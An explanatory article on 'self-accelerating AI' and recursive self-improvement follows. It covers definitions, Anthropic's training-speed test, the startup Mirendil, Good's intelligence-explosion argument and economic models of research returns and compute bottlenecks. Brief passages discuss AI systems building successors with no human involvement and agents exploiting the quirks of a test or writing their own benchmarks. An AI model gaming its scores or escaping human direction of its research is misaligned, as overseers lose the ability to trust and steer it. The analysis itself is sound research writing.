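# Self-accelerating AI: systems that improve themselves faster and faster in a chosen research direction

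## What self-accelerating AI means

Self-accelerating AI is artificial intelligence that does research in a direction people have chosen and uses the results to speed up its next advances. The founders of a startup called Mirendil brought the phrase into use in June 2026. The idea overlaps with the older one of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system carries out the next improvement. Self-accelerating AI must also improve at an increasing pace, so a system that kept improving itself but took longer each time would not qualify.

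### A system with one thing to improve

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against relying on the size of these speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and a 52-fold speed-up on this task does not make real training runs 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all start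 from the same code.

This test can be used to explain most of the subject's vocabulary. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training is the process that adjusts those numbers to make the program better at its job. The test involves two models, Claude and the small model whose training Claude is trying to speed up. Claude is acting as an agent because it works over many steps and uses tools, such as running code and reading a timer. The harness is the code around Claude that controls its tools, memory, search and checks. The evaluator is whatever determines whether a result is better. In this test it is a clock and a set of correctness checks, but in other work it might be a proof checker, another model or a person.

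There are also two distinct loops. The inner loop works on the research task by repeatedly rewriting code, running it and timing it. The outer loop changes the system that does that work, for instance by training a new Claude or rewriting the harness. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the outer loop ran through Anthropic as a whole, where staff, with growing help from Claude, built new models that did better in the same inner loop. The fast training scripts were answers to a test, and the test doesn't feed them back into Claude. So the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that later models are better at this kind of research, but no evidence that the earlier scripts made them better.

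### Where the phrase comes from

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, the founders of Mirendil, define self-accelerating AI as AI systems that can do AI research and engineering themselves, from low-level optimisation of computer systems up to scientific inquiry. Their definition is reported in Summify's *The Case for AI That Improves Itself* (2026), an automated summary of a podcast episode released on 24 June 2026 by the venture capital firm a16z, one of their investors. The founders gave AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an early example because it got stronger by learning from games against itself. Neyshabur and Mehta worked together at Google and then at Anthropic, which they left in December 2025 to found Mirendil. According to Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins, another investor, Neyshabur co-led a team at Anthropic trying to build an AI scientist, and Mehta started the company's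 effort to automate AI research.

The press immediately used the older term. Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*, presented the company as a seller of self-improving AI. Aemon, a startup backed by Y Combinator, also uses the new phrase. It advertises "self-accelerating AI research" that runs experiments inside a customer's code.

According to Summify's account of the podcast, Neyshabur and Mehta pictured a changing system of specialised and general models, possibly including people, rather than a single model rewriting itself. The system works as a more intelligent whole and builds the next generation of AI, which then joins it. They compared it to a company, which can achieve more than any brilliant individual but first has to solve problems of coordination, and they thought this gradual picture was more realistic than the science-fiction one. Their own first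 model, Mirendil-Base, came from such a mix of people and AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) describes how a researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, while agents ran the experiments.

If the system can include people, its purpose cannot be to remove them. Neyshabur drew this conclusion at a conference in December 2026. *An ex–Anthropic researcher wants to democratize recursive self-improvement to help advance science* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he distinguished automation, which aims to "remove humans from the loop", from acceleration, which aims only to get from one point to another faster, and added that "automation often ends up being a slower solution."

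An example makes the remark less paradoxical. Suppose a problem has five plausible lines of attack, each takes a week to try, and only one works. Agents that try them in random order will need three weeks on average. If a knowledgeable person can spot the right line after a day's thought, the agents finish in eight days, so removing the person more than doubles the time. Once the model chooses as well as the person does, the day of thought only adds delay. (Agents could also try all five lines at once, at five times the computing cost.) Whether automation helps or hurts therefore depends on research judgement, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Neyshabur thinks models are beginning to show it. He said that a model given five directions can now pick the most promising one, but that it is not autonomous enough and setting priorities remains part of the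 scientist's job.

Mirendil's backers draw the distinction less carefully. a16z's *Investing in Mirendil* mentions the cultural shift that comes when research teams have a mission "to replace themselves through automation". In *Mirendil*, Hamid (2026) promises a system that can keep improving itself "toward any goal you point it at", which still leaves the choice of goal to people.

### A working definition

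To judge whether a particular system is self-accelerating, one needs something tighter than a slogan. Four conditions capture what the phrase ought to mean:

1. People set the research direction.
2. The system does the research, which includes proposing ideas, running experiments and interpreting what comes back.
3. The results change the system that does the research.
4. Each further step of the same size then takes less time, with outside resources held fixed.

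Outside resources are anything that comes from elsewhere and could speed up the system regardless of its own discoveries, such as more computers, money or staff, new data, or a better model from another company. How "the same size" is measured can change whether a system counts as self-accelerating, so anyone making that claim has to choose the measure before the work starts.

Anthropic's speed test meets only the conditions on direction and research, because the scripts do not alter Claude. Hamid's summary of Mirendil's plan also meets the condition on self-improvement: "Better models do better research. Better research produces better models." This describes a feedback loop, but it would also be true of a loop that was slowing to a stop.

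A system can improve itself and still slow down. Suppose people tell a system to make the training of small models faster. Its experiments are short training runs, so its discoveries also speed up its own research. At first it can run 10 experiments a day and needs 100 to find a change that makes training 10% faster, which takes 10 days. With that change, it can run 11 experiments a day. But the easy improvements are gone, so the next 10% takes 150 experiments, or 13.6 days. The 10% after that takes 225 experiments at 12.1 a day, or 18.6 days. People set the direction, the system does the research and every result makes the system better, but each 10% gain takes longer than the last.

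Small changes to the assumptions reverse the outcome:

| Assumption | First 10% gain | Second 10% gain | Third 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gain needs 50% more experiments than the last | 10 days | 13.6 days | 18.6 days |
| Each gain needs 5% more experiments than the last | 10 days | 9.5 days | 9.1 days |
| Each gain needs 50% more experiments, and the owner doubles the computers after each gain | 10 days | 6.8 days | 4.6 days |

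Only the system whose gains need 5% more experiments each time is self-accelerating. Its speed grows by 10% a round while the difficulty grows by 5%, so each gain takes less time than the last. The general mathematics of acceleration builds on this comparison of growth rates. The system with the doubling computers has the most impressive record of the three, but it would be slowing down without the added computers. An observer who saw only the dates of its results would wrongly conclude that it was self-accelerating, so the definition has to mention outside resources.

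AlphaGo's self-play is a less clear example of self-accelerating AI than the founders' use of it suggests. It fits in part, because people chose the goal and the program improved by learning from games against itself. But as the program gets stronger, it only produces better games to learn from. It doesn't change the learning procedure its designers wrote, and nothing guarantees that each gain in strength will come sooner than the last.

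### Catching up with the frontier and moving it

The frontier in an area is the best result anyone has reached. A system behind the frontier has an advantage over one at the frontier, because somebody has already solved the lagging system's next problem and often published the solution.

AI systems perform differently in these two situations. CORE-Bench, a standard test, requires a model to rerun a published paper's code on its data and confirm the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is purely catching up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested the other situation. Researchers took questions from papers that humans had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had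 not yet published, and set agents to work on them without access to the papers. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering, but they did not respond well to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

Agents have done better on new questions when the scoring was clear. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves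 and had no finished answer to copy. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

The distinction between reproducing known results and finding new ones matters for self-acceleration because published work is an outside resource that keeps growing. A laboratory two years behind the leaders might have agents that read the literature and reproduce those two years of progress in four months. Its progress would be fast, and would perhaps speed up every month as the agents got better at reading papers. Once the laboratory reached the frontier, it would have no more published solutions to copy, and its pace from then on would be the first real measurement of what the system can do by itself. Some copying is also hard to detect, because a model's training data may already contain the methods it appears to discover.

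Beating the best known result does not establish acceleration either. Aemon says its system used under $10 of computing to beat Google DeepMind's 2025 result on circle packing, the problem of fitting circles into a space as efficiently as possible. That is a record, and anyone can check the answer, but a better arrangement of circles does not help the system find the next one.

### Good's argument and the definitions of RSI

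I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, made the classic argument for runaway improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

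Good's argument is weakest in the step from designing a better machine to an explosion. That step requires each generation's gain in design ability to outweigh the added difficulty of designing the next one, a premise missing from Good's passage. The slowing system in the table also produces a better version of itself in every round, but it never explodes. The condition about time is, in effect, the missing premise in a measurable form. Good also begins with a machine that beats people at everything, whereas self-acceleration could begin in a system that is bad at most things, as long as it is good at the particular research that speeds it up.

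Recent definitions of RSI keep Good's chain of designers but mostly leave out its speed. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that creates a better one, which creates a better one in turn, and so on. Anthropic defines RSI as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of AI research to AI systems, and reserves RSI for the full automation of that process, with no human intervention. In news coverage, the absence of people has become the core of the idea. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, explains RSI as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance".

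RSI is usually defined by who does the work and self-acceleration by how long the work takes, so either can occur without the other. A laboratory where people choose every question is self-accelerating if each new generation of models arrives in half the time of the one before because of what the last generation found, but it is not engaged in RSI under the Anthropic and AI Security Institute definitions. A sealed system that builds its successors without help, each taking twice as long as the last, is engaged in RSI but is not accelerating. The institute allows for this case, noting that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

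Anthropic sketches three futures: the trend stalls, efficiency gains compound while people still set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their successors by themselves. It thinks the second, which is the accelerating laboratory under another name, is the likely one. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each researcher now steers far more work than before, and this "still implies compounding acceleration". But steering more work doesn't by itself imply compounding. A researcher who steers ten times as much work has become faster once. The gain compounds only if the extra work brings forward the next gain, and the one after that. The number of people directing the work doesn't determine whether this happens.

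The choice of definition affects how to tell routine AI development apart from true recursive self-improvement (RSI), a question Jackson raises in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. If the criterion is autonomy, the answer depends on how much people still do, which shrinks gradually with no obvious threshold. Measuring how long progress takes with fixed resources gives a number, but that number is hard to get at a laboratory that buys new computers every month.

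### What counts as the self

Salvaggio's objection to RSI is more basic. He questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. An improvement loop needs a signal that distinguishes better from worse, and every automated signal is a stand-in for human judgement on some specific task. Something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio holds that today's models cannot do this equally well for every part of their own construction. Recent gains have come largely in areas such as code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and he sees no reason to assume that they extend to everything else a model would need to improve itself. He also expects many copies of one model, left to interact on their own, to converge on the same ideas, which he compares to microphone feedback.

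The objection fully applies to this definition, because two of the four conditions mention "the system" and the condition about time depends on what counts as outside it. If the system in the speed test is the Claude model alone, nothing improved during the test, because Claude's weights didn't change. If the system includes the harness, it could improve within a session, for example by saving a useful tool for later. If the system is Anthropic, it improved enormously between 2025 and 2026, but so does any company that hires well and buys more computers. The founders' picture of a self made of models and people is the most realistic of these but also the easiest to abuse, because a wide enough boundary would make every growing business count as self-accelerating.

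The definition still works if anyone claiming self-acceleration states in advance where the system's boundary lies, then holds constant what crosses it and the number of people inside. The people who set the direction may be part of the system, as at Mirendil, provided their number and working hours don't increase. Summify reports that Mirendil's founders want systems in which doubling the number of agents doubles the speed of solving problems. That would be a remarkable organisational achievement, but if the extra agents run on extra computers, the added speed comes from spending more and doesn't count as self-acceleration.

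Bookkeeping cannot resolve the part of Salvaggio's objection that concerns the evaluator. For the speed test, people had to write the correctness checks only once and could reuse them for each new model. Neyshabur hopes that companies working on Alzheimer's disease or cancer will eventually aim AI at that one problem, but progress there can't be measured with a clock. People would have to keep deciding what counts as better as the research moved on. If each decision takes a month, each step will take at least a month, however fast the agents become.

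## When feedback makes research speed up

A self-improving system accelerates only if its research speed grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Economists who study technological progress have a simple model in which a single number determines whether this happens.

### A model with two equations

Let S be the efficiency of the system's software. If S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, for instance by running twice as many copies of a model. Let R be all the research effort spent so far. The first equation describes how effort turns into better software:

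S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency, S, doubles when cumulative research effort, R, doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

The second equation describes how better software produces more effort:

dR/dt = cS

The left side is the amount of research done per unit of time, and c is a constant that depends on the hardware, which stays fixed. This equation closes the feedback loop. It assumes that AI does all the research, since the pace of human research would also depend on the number of people.

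For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the system now works twice as fast as it did at the same point in the previous doubling. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed shows how the time changes:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two go as follows:

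| r | Each doubling takes | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

The same formula applies to the examples that introduced self-acceleration. It gives an r of about 0.24 for the system that needed 50% more experiments for each successive 10% gain, and about 1.95 for the one that needed only 5% more.

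At r = 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. No real system reaches infinity, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that friction and limits normally bend such a curve into an S-shape long before then. The model is useful for judging whether progress is speeding up at a given moment, but it is a poor guide to where progress ends.

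Research gets harder in every row of the table. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more effort than the last. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not, by itself, evidence against acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard evidence, which comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. But these fields don't produce their own researchers. A better variety of wheat, for example, doesn't do agricultural research. In the model, without that feedback, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to R every year, and the percentage growth of S falls whatever the value of r, which is consistent with Bloom's findings.

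### Two thresholds for "faster"

There are two ways to measure the speed of S, and they give different thresholds. The absolute pace is the amount added per month:

dS/dt = rcR^(2r−1)

As R grows, this rises if r is above 0.5. The percentage growth rate divides the same quantity by S:

(dS/dt) ÷ S = rcR^(r−1)

This rises only if r is above 1.

At r = 0.5, in the first row of the table, S goes from 1 to 2 in a year, from 2 to 4 over the next two years, and from 4 to 8 over the four years after that, so it gains one unit a year throughout. At r = 0.7, the first three doublings take 12, 16 and 22 months, while the average gain rises from 1 unit a year to 1.5 and then 2.2. On a chart with a linear scale, this system's progress would curve upwards even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

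A developer whose system has an r between 0.5 and 1 could therefore truthfully claim acceleration by counting equal amounts, while a critic could truthfully deny it by counting equal percentages. Percentages are the better choice for the efficiency of research software, because a doubling always means that the same computers can do twice the work, whereas one more unit matters less as S grows. The literature also uses this stricter test, so r = 1 is the dividing line in what follows.

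### Estimating r from past research

If software efficiency S and research effort R are related by S = R^r, the growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of R. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the first growth rate by the second in fields where people did all the work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

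Eth and Davidson's best-documented case was image recognition. The research group Epoch found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson added a cruder calculation for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm had become 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

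Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures for gains that measures of training efficiency miss. Counting gains from later fine-tuning and from the tools built around a model might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting entirely new abilities might raise it by another factor of two. This brought the range to about 1 to 4. But all the data came from years when researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and try ideas that only work at larger scales. For a system on fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2.

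That range includes both outcomes, and the adjustments that produced it are judgements large enough to decide the answer. Counting researchers also gives a beginner the same weight as a leading scientist. The power law S = R^r is itself based partly on an analogy with products such as solar panels, whose cost has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Eth and Davidson defend the power law as better than the alternatives, but admit that if it is wrong, their analysis could be overturned.

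They also calculated how much r would matter if AI took over all the research when software was doubling every month. With r at 0.7, the system would fail the test for self-acceleration because each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. With r at 3, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and 8 days.

Later estimates remain fairly close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's range to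 calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck.

Tadepalli also objects to using a single number, r. In the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI are as good as a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits r into two numbers. Efficiency returns measure how much work a given amount of computing power does on research tasks that AI can already handle. Capability returns measure how quickly AI becomes able to do the tasks that only people can do now. Both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the tasks that still need people, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their time over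 more tasks.

For efficiency, Tadepalli estimated that the output from a given amount of computing power had grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, a return of 1.07. For capability, measured by the length of task AI can complete (in the time it takes a skilled person), the estimated return was 3.45. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as a probability, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. If that is right, rapid growth in the range of research tasks AI can do is weak evidence that progress will accelerate. How quickly the computing power needed for the same task falls matters more.

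### The economics of a partly automated loop

The loop described so far has AI doing all the research, but at today's companies people still do part of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a series of models that also cover this partly automated stage. They mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in conflicting ways, and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", their term for self-acceleration.

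Their building block is the elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the main model, better algorithms affect the rate of discovery in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which helps it find the next discovery. The strength of the second loop is the product of its links. Progress accelerates if

(direct effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

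Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4% and raises capability by 0.5%. If 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 1%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, and percentage growth slows down. If the same gain in capability raises it by 1.4%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and percentage growth speeds up. The effect of algorithms on capability is multiplied by the effect of capability on discovery, so weakness in either is enough to break the feedback loop.

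Richer models show how the feedback can weaken. People, data, or the computing power for experiments, training and running agents can become scarce. AI can also keep getting better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy grows much more slowly. In another version, AI helps with only one part of the work, which produces a temporary "growth spurt". Cunningham and colleagues also include financial loops, in which revenue from better AI buys more chips, though these chips come from outside the AI system.

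The estimate of where AI stood in 2026 uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Past data suggest that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the index. With r at 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

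The actual figure seems to have been lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have made them about nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

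That conclusion is fragile for two reasons. First, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have raised productivity much more than the early ones. If productivity had gone from two to four times its original level over just the last five points, the recent figure would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on r, which the calculation assumes is 1. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8% a point, which the estimated 9% would meet.

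In a note on an earlier version of their paper for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They are most uncertain about how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper asks AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The answer depends on these figures, and outsiders have to guess them if companies don't publish them.

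### Whether labour can replace computing power

Research effort has so far meant thinking, and extra copies of a model supply more of it. But AI researchers also have to test ideas, and their experiments use computing power that stays fixed in this model. The question is how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

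F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour from people and AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and L then grows without limit. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks to nothing and effective effort can never exceed

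(1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights on the two inputs, the most that unlimited labour could achieve is:

| σ | Maximum increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.61 | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar result. If σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If σ is 0.61, the limit is three times. σ is one of the most important numbers in the subject, and nobody has measured it well.

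A limit of 30 times would still allow a dramatic burst of progress, but the acceleration would have to end as extra labour stopped adding much to research. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for acceleration to continue in the long run. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the usual test. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so with two-thirds of the weight on computing power, r would have to exceed 3. A forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that this correction cuts their estimate of returns to about a third, which is below 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people would then already be making faster and faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

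Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to computing power as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. A simple version gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that labour replaces computing power easily. A second version assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing. They had only 27 yearly observations and, for lack of better figures, assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The results show that the argument depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models, but they do little to settle it.

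Whether feedback speeds up research depends on the size of experiment that researchers need. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them. But this doesn't help if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the best model's training run, because better algorithms make the best model more powerful without changing how many runs of that size the hardware can support. Eth and Davidson's other argument is more promising. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, and abundant AI labour could design small experiments more carefully, check them for bugs and stop them early. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether small experiments will remain informative as models grow.

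Past algorithms may also be a misleading guide to what is possible on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. This could mean that progress requires ever more computing power. It could also mean that researchers looked for algorithms that would use more computing power because they expected to have more every year. If so, a system confined to one data centre would look for different algorithms.

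### Training time and physical ceilings

Experiments can run side by side, but that doesn't make each training run any shorter. Suppose r is 2, and every doubling needs a three-month training run on top of the research. The doublings that took 12, 8.5 and 6 months now take 15, 11.5 and 9. They continue to shorten but never drop below three months, so the acceleration fades and growth approaches a steady 16-fold improvement per year.

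*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a general version of this limit. It defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for epidemics, that compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. Each cycle can multiply the gain by at most the reproduction number, however fast the research becomes. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if cycles last six months, and about fivefold if they last three. At that stage, a company would gain more from shortening its cycle than from adding researchers.

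Training runs could get shorter. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain for speed, so that a 30-fold gain might allow a run a third as long and a model ten times as large. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving one model after its initial training instead of training a new one from scratch. Neither group knows how much these methods can shorten training.

Rapid progress doesn't show that the reproduction number is above 1, since added money and computing power can also cause it. A system that has just passed 1 may also look the same as it did before. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can exceed 1 together when none does alone, because each uses the others' discoveries. A laboratory in that position would appear to be accelerating by itself but would slow down if its competitors stopped publishing.

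Fixed hardware limits how far software can improve, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. The distance to the limit is very uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Burtsev adds that a new kind of architecture could raise the ceiling on what a given approach can achieve, so acceleration could stop and later start again.

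### What changes in a narrow direction

Estimates of r describe whole fields, where researchers can move to a new problem when an old one stops yielding progress. A system with a single narrow research direction has less room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast.

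A narrow direction can therefore look most promising just before progress stops. For example, one system might have an r of 2 in an area where only an eightfold improvement is possible, while another has an r of 1 and plenty of room to improve. Both take 12 months to double the first time. The narrow system reaches its limit after about 26 months, when the broader one has improved less than fivefold. For two years the narrow system is ahead on every measure of acceleration, but by month 48 the broader system has improved 16-fold and the narrow one is still at eightfold.

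Experiments with agents show signs of this. Cunningham and others tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model whose training code people compete to speed up. Each 1% of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, as one would expect if agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle with the rest. But the agents' results come from a single run, so they are a weak basis for estimating where better models would level off.

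Results in a narrow direction, such as circle packing, may not speed up research at all. Results that do help may speed up only part of the work. Suppose research consists of training models and then analysing the results, and each stage takes half the time. Making training ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and making it instantaneous would only double the speed. After the tenfold speedup, further progress on training would therefore add little to the feedback loop, even if training could still become much faster.

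Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which favors narrow tasks such as speeding up code, since their results often are. A system can therefore have strong feedback but limited room to improve, in which case it will accelerate in bursts. To continue, it has to move to the next bottleneck once work on the current one stops producing gains, which it can do only if its research direction is broad enough to include both.

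## Choosing a research direction and scoring progress

Before a system can pursue a direction as broad as "make AI research faster", people have to decide what it may change and how to score those changes. The system then keeps the changes that raise the score, so the choice of score influences its work more than the original direction does.

### From a direction to a target

The contest to train NanoGPT faster shows how much a research direction can narrow when it is turned into a specific target. The goal of making AI research faster narrows to making models cheaper to train, and then to training one small model on a fixed set of text. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect tested agents built on 18 different models. It scored them by the number of training steps needed to bring the small model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen,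 down to 3.28. The agents could rewrite the training method, but they couldn't change the data or the program that verified records.

Every narrow research target leaves something out. A method that suits a small model may do nothing for a large one, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the contest would scale up or be useful in real training. The score also counts only the number of steps, not how long each one takes. A change that halved the number of steps but made each one take three times as long would set a record, even though training would take 50% longer.

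Designing good targets is becoming a bottleneck. After its agents did very well at studying how weak models can supervise strong ones, Anthropic concluded that the hard part of such research was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The evaluations have to let agents raise their scores without overfitting, that is, without exploiting the quirks of one particular test.

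Some companies hope to have the system design its own tests too. According to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, an investor in the startup Recursive, the company is building a system that learns to identify its own limitations and write its own benchmarks. The system would then not have to wait for people to design tests. But a system that defines what counts as better also largely chooses its research direction, and the working definition of self-accelerating AI leaves that choice to people.

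### What makes a direction suitable

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as in sudoku. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. The tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone can agree on. Checking them takes seconds, can be done for many answers at once, and gives a result that closely tracks each answer's quality and can be used to rank them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

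His list concerns what AI can learn to do. A system that is supposed to keep getting faster needs a slightly different one:

1. The score rises only when the real goal comes closer.
2. Each trial is quick and cheap.
3. Repeating a trial gives nearly the same score.
4. The best known result is still far from the best possible one.
5. People outside the system can check the results.

Wei's idea of low noise covers both the first and third of these criteria, but failing to meet each one requires a different fix. Averaging over many runs reduces random error but doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. A very precise wrong score may be worse than an imprecise one because people trust it more.

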